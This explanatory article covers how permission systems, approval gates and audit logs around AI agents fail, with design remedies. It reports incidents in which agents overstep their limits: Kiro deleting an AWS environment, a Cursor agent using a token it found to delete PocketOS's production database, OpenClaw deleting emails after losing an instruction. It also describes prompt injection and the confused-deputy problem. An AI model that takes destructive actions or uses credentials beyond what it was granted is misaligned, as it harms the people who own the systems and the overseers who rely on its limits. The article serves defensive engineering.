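# How audit logs, approval gates and permission systems around AI fail, and how to engineer them better

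## The three controls and how they cause failures

Organisations that let AI systems act on their computers use controls to prevent damage and to find out afterwards what caused it. Most set-ups include three. A *permission system* is the software and rules that decide which identities may perform which actions. An *approval gate* is a point where an action waits until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. An *audit log* is a record of each action, including who or what performed it, on which resource, when, and with what result.

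All three controls are older than modern AI and its *agents*, which are AI models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a shell, a mailbox or a cloud service. An engineer can read an ordinary program's code and list the calls it will make, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so its code shows which tools it has but not how it will use them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, therefore tells customers to assume that an agent may use any permission they give it.

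### One deletion, from request to log entry

Suppose a developer asks Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells, to cut storage costs. Kiro wrongly concludes that a bucket (a container for files in AWS's storage service) is unused and proposes to delete it.

Kiro checks the proposed command against rules stored on the developer's machine. According to Kiro's *Permissions* documentation page, a rule can deny an action, ask the user about it or allow it silently, and the strictest matching rule wins. If no rule covers the deletion, Kiro shows the developer a prompt, which is the approval gate. The developer can allow this one command or choose "Always allow", which saves a rule that allows matching commands from then on. Kiro also has a mode in which a model replaces the developer as the reviewer and judges whatever the rules leave undecided.

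Once the developer agrees, the command goes to AWS under the developer's credentials, and AWS runs another permission check. The credentials usually belong to a *role*, a named set of permissions that people or programs can take on. Granting permissions to roles rather than to individuals is called role-based access control. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, AWS authenticates the sender, processes the circumstances of the request and decides whether to allow it. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* explains that AWS refuses a request unless a policy explicitly allows the action, and that an applicable deny overrides any allow.

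Customers can also write a deny rule that applies only to agents. The tool servers that AWS runs for agents label every request they forward, and AWS publishes a sample policy that denies bucket deletion requests with that label. The developer's earlier click on "Allow" doesn't override this, because it cannot add a permission the role lacks.

If the role does permit the deletion, the storage service carries it out and CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, writes an entry. According to AWS, the entry's fields include the time, identity, action, resource, request parameters and any error, so CloudTrail records refused attempts too. The entry cannot stop the deletion, and much of its later use depends on the identity field. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a *principal* as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore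 as the unit of accountability. When an agent borrows its developer's role, the two share one principal, and an investigator may be unable to tell from the identity alone which of them made the request.

### Missed harm, and harm from the control itself

A control can miss a harm it is meant to stop. The role in the example may grant access to far more buckets than the job needs. The developer may click through the prompt out of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many similar requests. AWS acknowledges that log entries can arrive late and that, very rarely, an outage prevents a service from logging its events at all.

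A control can also cause a failure when there is no attacker and no dangerous request to block. On 12 June 2025, Google's Service Control, which checks requests against policies and quotas, crashed around the world. According to the central passage of Google's incident report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), someone inserted a policy change with unintended blank fields into the database that Service Control reads. The database copied the change to every region within seconds, and the service crashed repeatedly in each region when it read the blank fields. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, describes the fault as an attempt to use data that did not exist. Google had taken the usual precaution of releasing the faulty code region by region, but the code ran only when a policy change of that sort arrived, and none arrived during the release. Designers of such a service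 have to choose in advance whether requests should pass unchecked while it is down (fail open) or stop (fail closed).

Outages are the most visible harm these controls cause. A broken permission system can lock out the people who need to repair it. A log that copies the parameters of each request may also copy passwords or customer data, exposing them to everyone who can read the log.

False confidence is harder to notice. AWS used to let customers block its agent server with deny rules that named actions specific to that server. It then simplified the scheme, and AWS now states in its troubleshooting guide that the old rules "no longer have any effect". A customer who never read the guide still has a rule forbidding agents to use the server, but agents can use it anyway. That customer is arguably worse off than one who never wrote a rule, because the old rule gives them a reason to believe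 that agents are blocked.

Reducing one of the two sorts of failure tends to increase the other. Sending every request through one checking service leaves fewer ways to bypass the check, but one bad policy entry can then stop every request. Adding approval prompts catches some bad actions but wears out the people who answer them.

### Four recurring causes

The simplest cause is misconfiguration, which means somebody set the control up wrongly. In 2025 a malicious instruction for the AI model was found in the Amazon Q extension, an AI coding assistant for the editor VS Code. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, AWS attributed it to an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token in the project's build settings. A token is a string that gives its holder a set of permissions, so an attacker with little access can gain much more through a token whose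 scope is too wide.

Other controls are right at first but go out of date. A *stale entry* is a permission, token, exception or saved approval that remains valid after the reason for it has ended. Kiro's "Always allow" button can easily create one. When a user approves a command that adds one documentation folder to a code repository, Kiro suggests a saved rule that covers the same command for any folder, and the user can apply the rule to all projects. The rule remains until somebody removes it, even though the documentation work may be finished that day.

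Over-trust means relying on a control, or on an AI system's output, more than its record justifies. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week, according to a Financial Times report cited in Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon attributed one of them to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer was the human check on the agent but did not catch the error. Wharton says Amazon then added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, but the company told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers need no such sign-off. Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

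The remaining cause is concentrated access, where one person, credential or service holds so much access that a single fault there affects everything. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) opens with an example from Google, which had an internal password manager where employees stored and shared secrets for outside services. In September 2012, a harmless company-wide announcement set off a chain of failures in that service, and recovery required a power drill.

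### Four principles from 1975

Most of the remedies in use today go back to the eight design principles for protection mechanisms in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. Four of the principles apply most directly to permissions and approvals.

*Least privilege* means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs and, in current practice, only for as long as it needs them. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for it was to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies to well-meaning agents as much as to malicious ones. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to check after an incident, because fewer held the permission in question.

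*Fail-safe defaults* means that access is denied unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer lists what to allow and forgets something, a legitimate user is refused and complains, and the designer fixes the list. If the designer instead lists what to forbid and forgets something, everything appears to work, and the hole may stay open for years. AWS follows this principle by denying access by default, and the defunct deny rules for its agent server show the weakness of relying on prohibitions.

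*Complete mediation* is the rule that a system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of schemes that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. "Always allow" is one such remembered result. Agents also create a newer way to avoid the check. AWS warns that an agent with shell access can bypass the tool servers and call cloud services directly. Its requests then lack the agent label, so a rule that depends on the label does not apply, although the role's ordinary limits still do.

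*Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise the system. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. Their glossary also defines a precursor of the approval gate, the *prescript*, which is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access and that lets a person judge whether the access is needed.

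They did not regard the principles as absolute. Breaking one is a sign of possible trouble, which the designer should either deal with or show to be unimportant.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, was interrupted in one of AWS's two Regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives a full summary of the report. According to that account, engineers had allowed the AI coding tool Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. AWS had treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and given them the same permissions. The engineers did not need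 a second person's approval, as they normally would have. The newspaper also reported another incident involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer, and quoted a senior AWS employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It stressed that the incident affected only one service in one of 39 Regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and led to no customer inquiries. It argued that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also said the staff member had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting.

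Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS. It had earlier told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both replies can be true if something went wrong that customers couldn't see, and AWS's statement to TechRadar for *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* does refer to safeguards added after "these events", in the plural.

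Both sides agree that the interruption happened in December and affected AWS's cost-management tools, that an engineer was using Kiro, and that the permissions were too broad. They also agree that AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The claims that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro deleted a production environment come from the newspaper's sources. Amazon called the interruption "brief" without giving its length and, as TechTarget points out, neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. The audit log should show whether a deletion took place, when, and under which role, but AWS has kept its internal review private.

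The dispute over "user error" matters less to people building controls than to Amazon. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have done the same damage, but its description of the AI tool's involvement as a coincidence is less convincing. According to AWS's own April 2026 guidance on agents, developers hold broad roles on the understanding that they will use judgement about what to delete, and an agent that inherits such a role works without that judgement and at machine speed.

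The point about Kiro's defaults is also less certain than it sounds. Kiro's *Autopilot*, a documentation page for the desktop editor, describes a default mode in which the agent runs commands without asking for approval at each step. The command-line version asks before using a tool that lacks explicit permission, unless the user has chosen to trust all tools. The documentation for that setting warns that a request to "optimize my EC2 instances" (rented servers) might terminate running ones, and advises against using the setting in production. Neither account of the December incident specifies which mode the engineer was using, so it is unclear whether the default settings produced an approval prompt.

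The failure violated two of the 1975 principles: least privilege, because the role had more access than it needed, and separation of privilege, because no second person had to approve the change. Mandatory peer review fixes the second problem. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, addressed the first when she told TechTarget that engineers should not generally be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. Amazon named peer review and staff training among its new safeguards but did not say whether it had narrowed the role.

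## Setting what an AI system is permitted to do

In the Cost Explorer incident, an AI tool reportedly shared its operator's role, which was too broad for the job. An organisation can instead set an agent's permissions separately, in five steps:

1. Give the agent its own identity and credentials, not a person's login.
2. List the actions the task needs and the resource each action touches.
3. Grant those permissions, with an expiry date where the platform supports one.
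4. Deny everything else by default.
5. Attempt forbidden actions with the agent's credentials and check that the system refuses them.

This advice is old, but agents make it harder to follow because nobody knows in advance exactly what access an agent will need, and because an agent that is denied access may try to get it another way.

### A separate identity for the agent

People commonly give an agent their own password or access key, according to *Back to the Future*, which NIST, the US standards institute, published in August 2026. The paper warns against this because investigators then can't tell the agent's actions from the person's. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

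Companies can already use SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs identities they can prove, and OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets a user grant an application limited access without handing over a password. Consumer services have a harder problem, because a shop has little control over the agents its customers use and may be unable to tell an agent from a customer.

In October, NIST published ten tenets in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, investigators should be able to trace an agent to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet.

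Cybersecurity agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on agentic AI on 1 May. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* lists excessive access among its five main categories of risk. The agencies warn that poor management of an agent's privileges can change the impact of a bug "from minor to catastrophic", in a passage quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. Ideally, they would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*.

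### How role-based access control reaches a decision

A role-based system keeps two lists. One records which roles each identity holds. The other records which permissions each role contains, where a permission is a pair made of an action and a resource. When a request arrives, the system authenticates the sender, looks up the sender's roles and searches them for the requested pair. If R(i) is the set of roles that identity i holds, and P(r) is the set of permissions in role r, the rule is:

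i may perform action a on resource x if and only if (a, x) ∈ P(r) for at least one r ∈ R(i).

Suppose an agent holds only the role "report-reader", which contains the pair (read, invoices). Its request to read invoices succeeds, and its request to delete them fails because the role doesn't contain (delete, invoices). An administrator who wants ten agents to read invoices can assign them all to this role instead of writing ten sets of rules.

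An identity has every permission granted by any of its roles, so adding a role never reduces its access. Giving an agent a second, narrower role therefore doesn't restrict it. To restrict the agent, an administrator has to remove the first role or, on platforms such as AWS, write an explicit deny.

Roles multiply because tasks differ in small ways. Six permissions can form 63 non-empty sets, and any of them might be right for some task. A firm with ten teams and three environments needs thirty roles to give each team its own role in each environment, and sixty if it wants a read-only version of each. Few administrators want to maintain that many, so they merge roles or add missing permissions to existing ones. Everyone with that role then gets the new permission, and few of them will ask to have it removed, so roles tend to grow. NIST lists such "entitlements creep" among the reasons broad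 roles remain a problem.

An unneeded permission is riskier for an AI agent to have than for an employee, because an agent trying several ways to reach its goal may come across a permission that an employee might never think of using. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites the case of Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025. The agent's configuration gave it write access to production during a development task.

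Some newer methods set permissions for each task, so no role has to fit every combination. Rich Authorization Requests, an addition to OAuth, lets a program request more specific permissions than the fixed scopes of older tokens allow. MiniScope, a research system covered in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), uses a mathematical optimiser to find the smallest sufficient set of privileges.

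Permissions for an agent are hard to list in advance because the agent works out its needs as it goes. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, contrast this with phone apps, which can ask for permissions at installation because their developers know what they will need. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that no user can specify every permission before the task begins. That is true of open-ended tasks, but it doesn't justify granting broad permissions at the start. The owner can grant the permissions the agent is known to need and add others when it reports a refusal.

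This relies on the agent reporting a wrongful refusal, as Saltzer and Schroeder expected a user to do. An agent may look for another credential instead.

### A worked example with six permissions

Take three actions (read, write and delete) in two environments: staging, where developers test changes, and production. That makes six permissions. The developer holds all six. The agent's role contains four, because it leaves out deletion in both environments. The task is to update some test data, which requires reading and writing in staging. The agent should have only the permissions that appear in all three sets. With U for the user's set, A for the agent's role and T for the task:

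U ∩ A ∩ T = {read staging, write staging}.

| Permission | Developer | Agent's role | Task | Intended result | After finding the developer's token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read staging | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Write staging | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Delete staging | Yes | No | No | Refuse | Allow |
| Read production | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse | Allow |
| Write production | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse | Allow |
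| Delete production | Yes | No | No | Refuse | Allow |

In many set-ups, the task exists only as a sentence in the prompt and is never passed to a permission system. The agent therefore has U ∩ A, which is four permissions, including write access to production. To reduce these to two, someone has to turn the task into a rule, for example by issuing a token that covers only staging.

Suppose a file on the same machine contains a token with all the developer's permissions. A service that receives this token checks what the token allows, without checking the agent's role. If K is the set of permissions granted by any credential the agent can find and use, the agent's actual permissions are (U ∩ A ∩ T) ∪ K. Here K contains all six permissions, so the agent has all six. An administrator who inspected the agent's role would see nothing wrong, and a deny rule attached to that role wouldn't help,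 because the request arrives under the developer's identity.

NIST says people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, text documents and logs. A technique called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. It gives less protection against an agent on the developer's own machine if the agent can use the key too.

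### The confused deputy problem

The developer's permissions exclude nothing in the example, but they matter when many people share one agent. In the *confused deputy* problem, a program with wide permissions (the deputy) acts on behalf of someone with narrow ones.

An AI office assistant might have access to every personnel file, because the HR department needs it to, and also be open to questions from any employee. An employee who can't open a colleague's file could then ask the assistant to summarise it. The file store would check the assistant's permissions rather than the employee's, and return the file. The employee would learn what is in the file even though every check worked as designed.

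Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer service agent, which must serve many people without letting any of them use it to carry out malicious acts. They cite a June 2026 report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers used Meta's AI support bot to take over Instagram accounts.

The usual remedy is to send the requester's identity along with the request, so that the file store can check both sets of permissions. If one agent passes work to another, each agent in the chain has to pass the identity on as well. Transaction Tokens, a specification that NIST mentions, is an attempt to do this while reducing the authority at each handover.

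Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, is a harder version of the problem. The request really comes from whoever wrote the web page or email, but the agent makes it in the developer's name. Checking the user's permissions doesn't help, because the developer does have permission. A limit set by the task can still stop the request, provided that ordinary software enforces it and the model cannot change it. This is presumably why the NIST tenets, as summarized by Biometric Update, require a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions to stop a confused deputy. "Deterministic" means that the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer.

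### PocketOS and Railway

In April 2026 a small company called PocketOS lost its production database for about two days because a stray token had too much authority. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and it kept its data at Railway, a cloud hosting company. The founder of PocketOS described the incident on X in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

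On Friday 24 April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which is Railway's term for a unit of storage. The agent looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use, and deleted the production database. Crane says it took nine seconds.

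The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, though neither company's account contradicts this one.

Two design choices at Railway made matters worse. Someone who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway also stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted with the data. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

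On Sunday Crane announced that he had been in touch with Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and had his data back. Both men said the restoration took 30 minutes, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. That time is measured from when the two made contact, not from the deletion.

Railway's version of events is Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It agrees with Crane's about the token on the disk, the single request and the missing delay. The two accounts differ on how far customers could limit a token. Crane wrote that Railway had no scoped tokens and that every token was "effectively root", meaning that it had unlimited power. Abdelwahab lists four levels:

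- an account token, which covers everything in the account
- a workspace token
- a project token, which customers can narrow to one environment
- OAuth, which offers finer permissions and is meant for third-party apps.

The PocketOS token was an account token. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave tokens too much access.

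Crane was therefore wrong that tokens had no scopes, but his complaint was partly justified. The first three levels differ in how much of the account they cover but, as Abdelwahab describes them, not in which actions they allow. A token limited to staging would have saved the database, but one issued for managing domains in production might still have been able to delete it.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Both accounts are compatible with what happened, since the copies Crane could see disappeared but Railway's staff restored the data. But a customer can't base a recovery plan on copies that only the supplier can reach.

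Some readers blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS). That fairly describes what he intended, but anyone who lets an agent read a file also lets it use the tokens inside, whether they mean to or not.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to volume deletions through the API (*Changelog #0288*). It also delays backup deletions and has promised to review how it presents token scopes. It recommends that agents use its MCP server (MCP is a protocol for connecting models to tools), which issues short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk and lets the user choose which projects to expose. An agent that finds an old account token can still bypass the server, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

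The delay is the most valuable of these changes because it works no matter who holds the token or why. But it covers only deletion, and somebody has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. An account token still gives its holder access to everything else in the account.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

PocketOS had also given its agent written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted one it had broken, which prohibited running destructive commands unless someone had requested them.

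An agent can also lose an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

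Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary. In Yue's case, the summary left out the instruction to wait. Weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox couldn't have revealed this problem if those sessions were never long enough to need a summary.

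Yan (2026) observes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. An instruction is part of the text the model uses to decide what to do next, while a permission is a condition that another program checks after the model has decided. If Yue's agent had held a credential for reading and labelling mail but not for deleting it, the mail server would have refused the deletions even after the instruction was lost.

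Many products blur this distinction. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products and found that 14 let users write policies. Products commonly accept these policies as plain-language files, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, and rely on the model to follow them, which the researchers compare to asking the agent "to promise to behave".

Instructions are still worth writing because they can express wishes that no permission system can represent, such as leaving a landlord's emails alone, and an agent will usually follow them. But anyone who cannot accept an agent taking a particular action should withhold permission for it.

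### What current permission systems offer

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Twelve keep the user's effort low, eleven express their rules in a formal language, and twelve enforce them deterministically, but none does all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and none comes with a proof that its enforcement code is correct.

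The two researchers also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and several settings didn't do what their labels suggested. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each tool. Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the request was tagged as not requiring approval. The researchers concluded that a model sometimes reviews such actions in the user's place, and they found no way to turn this off except by blocking the tool.

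Users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, could not revoke its access to a folder once they had granted it, and old sessions kept their access when reopened. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail there without the permission that the ordinary chat mode needed. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was clearer, with a visible switch for its automatic reviewer, which was off by default. However, users could only turn the reviewer on for all tools or none.

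The researchers could see these products only from the outside, and the companies may have changed them since. Still, the findings are a good reason not to treat a setting's label as proof of what it does.

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the user's effort by predicting what the user would decide. They showed 205 participants scenarios in which an AI assistant might share personal data, and recorded what each would permit. Their system combines a language model, which sees some of a person's earlier decisions, with a method that draws on the choices of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system made only its most confident predictions and left the other decisions unmade. With no history for a person, accuracy was 66.9%, and including decisions from one to four earlier queries improved that by 10.8%.

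An error rate of about 15% is too high for a system that grants access by itself, at least when the data is sensitive. Participants also often granted too much or too little access, so a perfect predictor of their choices would reproduce those mistakes. The study covered data sharing but not actions such as deletion. Such a predictor seems better suited to suggesting permissions within limits someone has already set.

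### Testing that the system refuses

In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published practices aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they advise designing controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". It is better for a system's owner to find the misconfigurations before an agent does.

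To test whether the permission system blocks a forbidden action, the tester should send the request directly from a script that uses the agent's credentials. If the tester asks the agent instead, the model may decline, which leaves the permission system untested. The request should target a disposable resource in case it succeeds. The tester should also check why a request failed, because an error such as "not found" may only mean that the tester mistyped a name. In the worked example, the tester needs to confirm four refusals: deletion in staging and all three actions in production.

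All four tests would pass even on a machine that also held the developer's token, so the tester has to search everything the agent can read, including configuration files, environment variables and old logs, and find out what each credential allows. At PocketOS, a search might have found the domain token, and a trial deletion of an empty volume would have shown its real scope. The owner should repeat the tests whenever the role, the machine or the supplier's rules change. When some AWS customers' deny rules for the AWS agent server silently stopped working, a single request could have revealed the failure.

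## Removing permissions and approvals that are out of date

Testing an agent's permissions shows only that they were right on the day of the test. Later the task ends, or the developer who set up the agent leaves, and the permissions stay in force because nobody removes them. Permissions go out of date in at least six ways.

| Stale entry | How it arises | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Access of departed staff | The employer closes the person's main account, but tokens the person created still work | The leaving date in the personnel system |
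| Access for a finished project | People move to other work without telling whoever manages the roles | A closing date set at the start |
| Temporary exception | Someone widens a role to meet a deadline or fix a fault and forgets to narrow it again | An expiry time set with the exception |
| Long-lived token | The token has no expiry date, and copies remain in files, build settings and suppliers' databases | Expiry, or regular replacement |
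| Saved "always allow" rule | A user answers one prompt, and the software applies the answer to later requests | The end of the session or project, or a change in what the user approved |
| Cached permission decision | A server stores the result of a check to save time and reuses it after the permission has changed | A short lifetime for stored results |

Agents make it harder to remove access when an employee leaves. A personnel system records the day the employee leaves, and that record can trigger the closure of the employee's accounts. But the system usually has no entry for an agent the employee set up, so the agent may keep running on a token nobody else knows about.

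### How stale entries accumulate

Temporary grants pile up even in an organisation that reviews them regularly. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, gives the size of the pile. The average number of items in a system, L, equals the average rate at which they arrive, λ, multiplied by the average time each one stays, W:

L = λW.

Suppose an organisation grants 50 permissions a week, each for a task that takes one week, and removes them only at a review every 13 weeks. A permission granted just after a review lasts 13 weeks and one granted just before the next review lasts almost no time, so the average is 6.5 weeks. The organisation therefore has an average of 50 × 6.5 = 325 permissions in force, of which only about 50 are for tasks still under way.

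This assumes that each review cancels every temporary grant, including those less than a week old. If reviewers leave the newest grants until the next review, the average rises to 375.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss a fifth of the grants each time, a fifth stay for another 13 weeks, a fifth of those for 13 weeks more, and so on. This adds 13 × (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + …) = 3.25 weeks to the average lifetime, and the number in force rises to 50 × 9.75, or about 490. For any review interval T and miss rate m (here, the share of grants that a review wrongly leaves in place), the formula is:

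L = λT × (½ + m / (1 − m)).

| How grants end | Average lifetime | Grants in force |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry after seven days | 1 week | 50 |
| Review every 13 weeks, none missed | 6.5 weeks | 325 |
| Review every 13 weeks, a fifth missed | 9.75 weeks | about 490 |
| Review every 13 weeks, half missed | 19.5 weeks | 975 |
| Review every 13 weeks, nine-tenths missed | 123.5 weeks | about 6,200 |

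The last figure would take years to reach, but it shows what happens when reviewers approve nearly everything. By the same formula, more frequent reviews can make up for some carelessness. Reviewers who miss a fifth but work twice as often leave about 245 grants in force, which is fewer than perfect reviewers leave when they work every 13 weeks. In practice, though, doubling the number of reviews may make reviewers more careless.

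A count of grants is only a rough measure of risk, because one forgotten administrator token can matter more than hundreds of forgotten permissions to read a test folder.

### The delay between removal and refusal

Removing a permission doesn't always end access immediately. A large permission system keeps copies of its rules in many places, and a server with an old copy may still allow requests that the current rules forbid.

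Google dealt with this problem in Zanzibar, the system that checks permissions for Calendar, Drive, YouTube and hundreds of its other services. Zanzibar stores more than two trillion entries, copies them to more than 30 locations and answers over 10 million requests a second (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, *Zanzibar*, 2019). Each entry belongs to an access control list, which records who may do what to an object such as a document. If Zanzibar consulted the latest version of the list for every request, it would have to wait for messages to cross the world, and requests would fail whenever those connections failed.

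Slightly out-of-date access lists cause what the paper calls the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add something to the document that Bob shouldn't see. If Bob opens the document through a server that still has the old list, he can read the new text.

A similar mistake can happen with two permission changes. For example, Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list, and Charlie then moves documents into the folder, so they inherit that list. If the move reaches a server before Bob's removal does, Bob can read the documents.

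Zanzibar prevents both by timestamping every change to an access list so that a change that follows from another always has the later time. A server answers each request from a snapshot of the lists at a single moment. A snapshot that includes the move into the folder therefore also includes Bob's earlier removal.

To protect new text in a document, Google's engineers added a consistency token, which they call a *zookie*. It is a marker of time and grants no access by itself. It works as follows:

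1. When Charlie saves his text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he may change the document. Zanzibar checks the latest list and returns a zookie containing the current timestamp.
2. The document service stores the zookie together with the new text.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the zookie with its request.
4. Zanzibar answers from a snapshot at least as recent as the zookie.

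If Alice removed Bob at 10:00:00 and Charlie saved the text at 10:00:05, Zanzibar must use a snapshot from 10:00:05 or later. Any such snapshot includes Bob's removal. In symbols:

T(removal) < T(new content) ≤ T(check).

A server whose copy stops at 09:59:58 has to fetch newer data before it answers. This is slow but rarely necessary, because most of the documents people open haven't just been changed. Requests with a zookie more than ten seconds old, which a nearby server could usually answer, were about a hundred times as common as requests with a newer one.

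Bob may still briefly keep access to the old text, which he could already have read. The guarantee holds only if the application stores the zookie and sends it back. When a request arrives without one, Zanzibar uses a reasonably recent snapshot, which may predate the removal.

Zanzibar checks permission to change content more strictly than permission to read it, always using the latest access list. Systems that control agents should make the same distinction. An agent that can read a file for a few seconds too long because of a cached decision usually sees only what it could have seen a moment earlier. Deleting a database does new harm, so the system should check the current rules before any deletion or payment. A small organisation with one permission database can check the current rules for every action, including reads.

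### Trivy and the order of revocation

Security teams usually *rotate* credentials after a theft, which means replacing them and revoking the old ones. A 2026 breach of Trivy shows how this can fail. Aqua Security maintains Trivy, a free program that scans software for security holes. Many software projects run it inside automated build systems that also hold the projects' passwords and tokens, so a malicious copy of Trivy can steal many of these credentials.

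- **27–28 February.** An attacker exploited a misconfigured build job in Trivy's GitHub account and stole the access token of aqua-bot, the account that ran the project's automation. According to Sharma (2026), in *Trivy Compromised a Second Time*, the attacker was an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw, which made the code repository private and deleted many releases. Snyk adds that the attacker published a fake Trivy extension that tried to misuse AI coding agents on users' machines.
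- **28 February–1 March.** The Trivy team replaced aqua-bot's token. Six scheduled runs of one job then failed in a row before the job worked again on the evening of 1 March. The team disclosed the breach that day and spent a few days replacing credentials.
- **19 March, 17:43 UTC.** The attacker used aqua-bot to publish an infected version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system, to code that stole credentials.
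- **19 March, 20:38 UTC.** The team contained the attack, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). But the exposure times in GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) show that trivy-action remained infected until about 05:40 the next morning.
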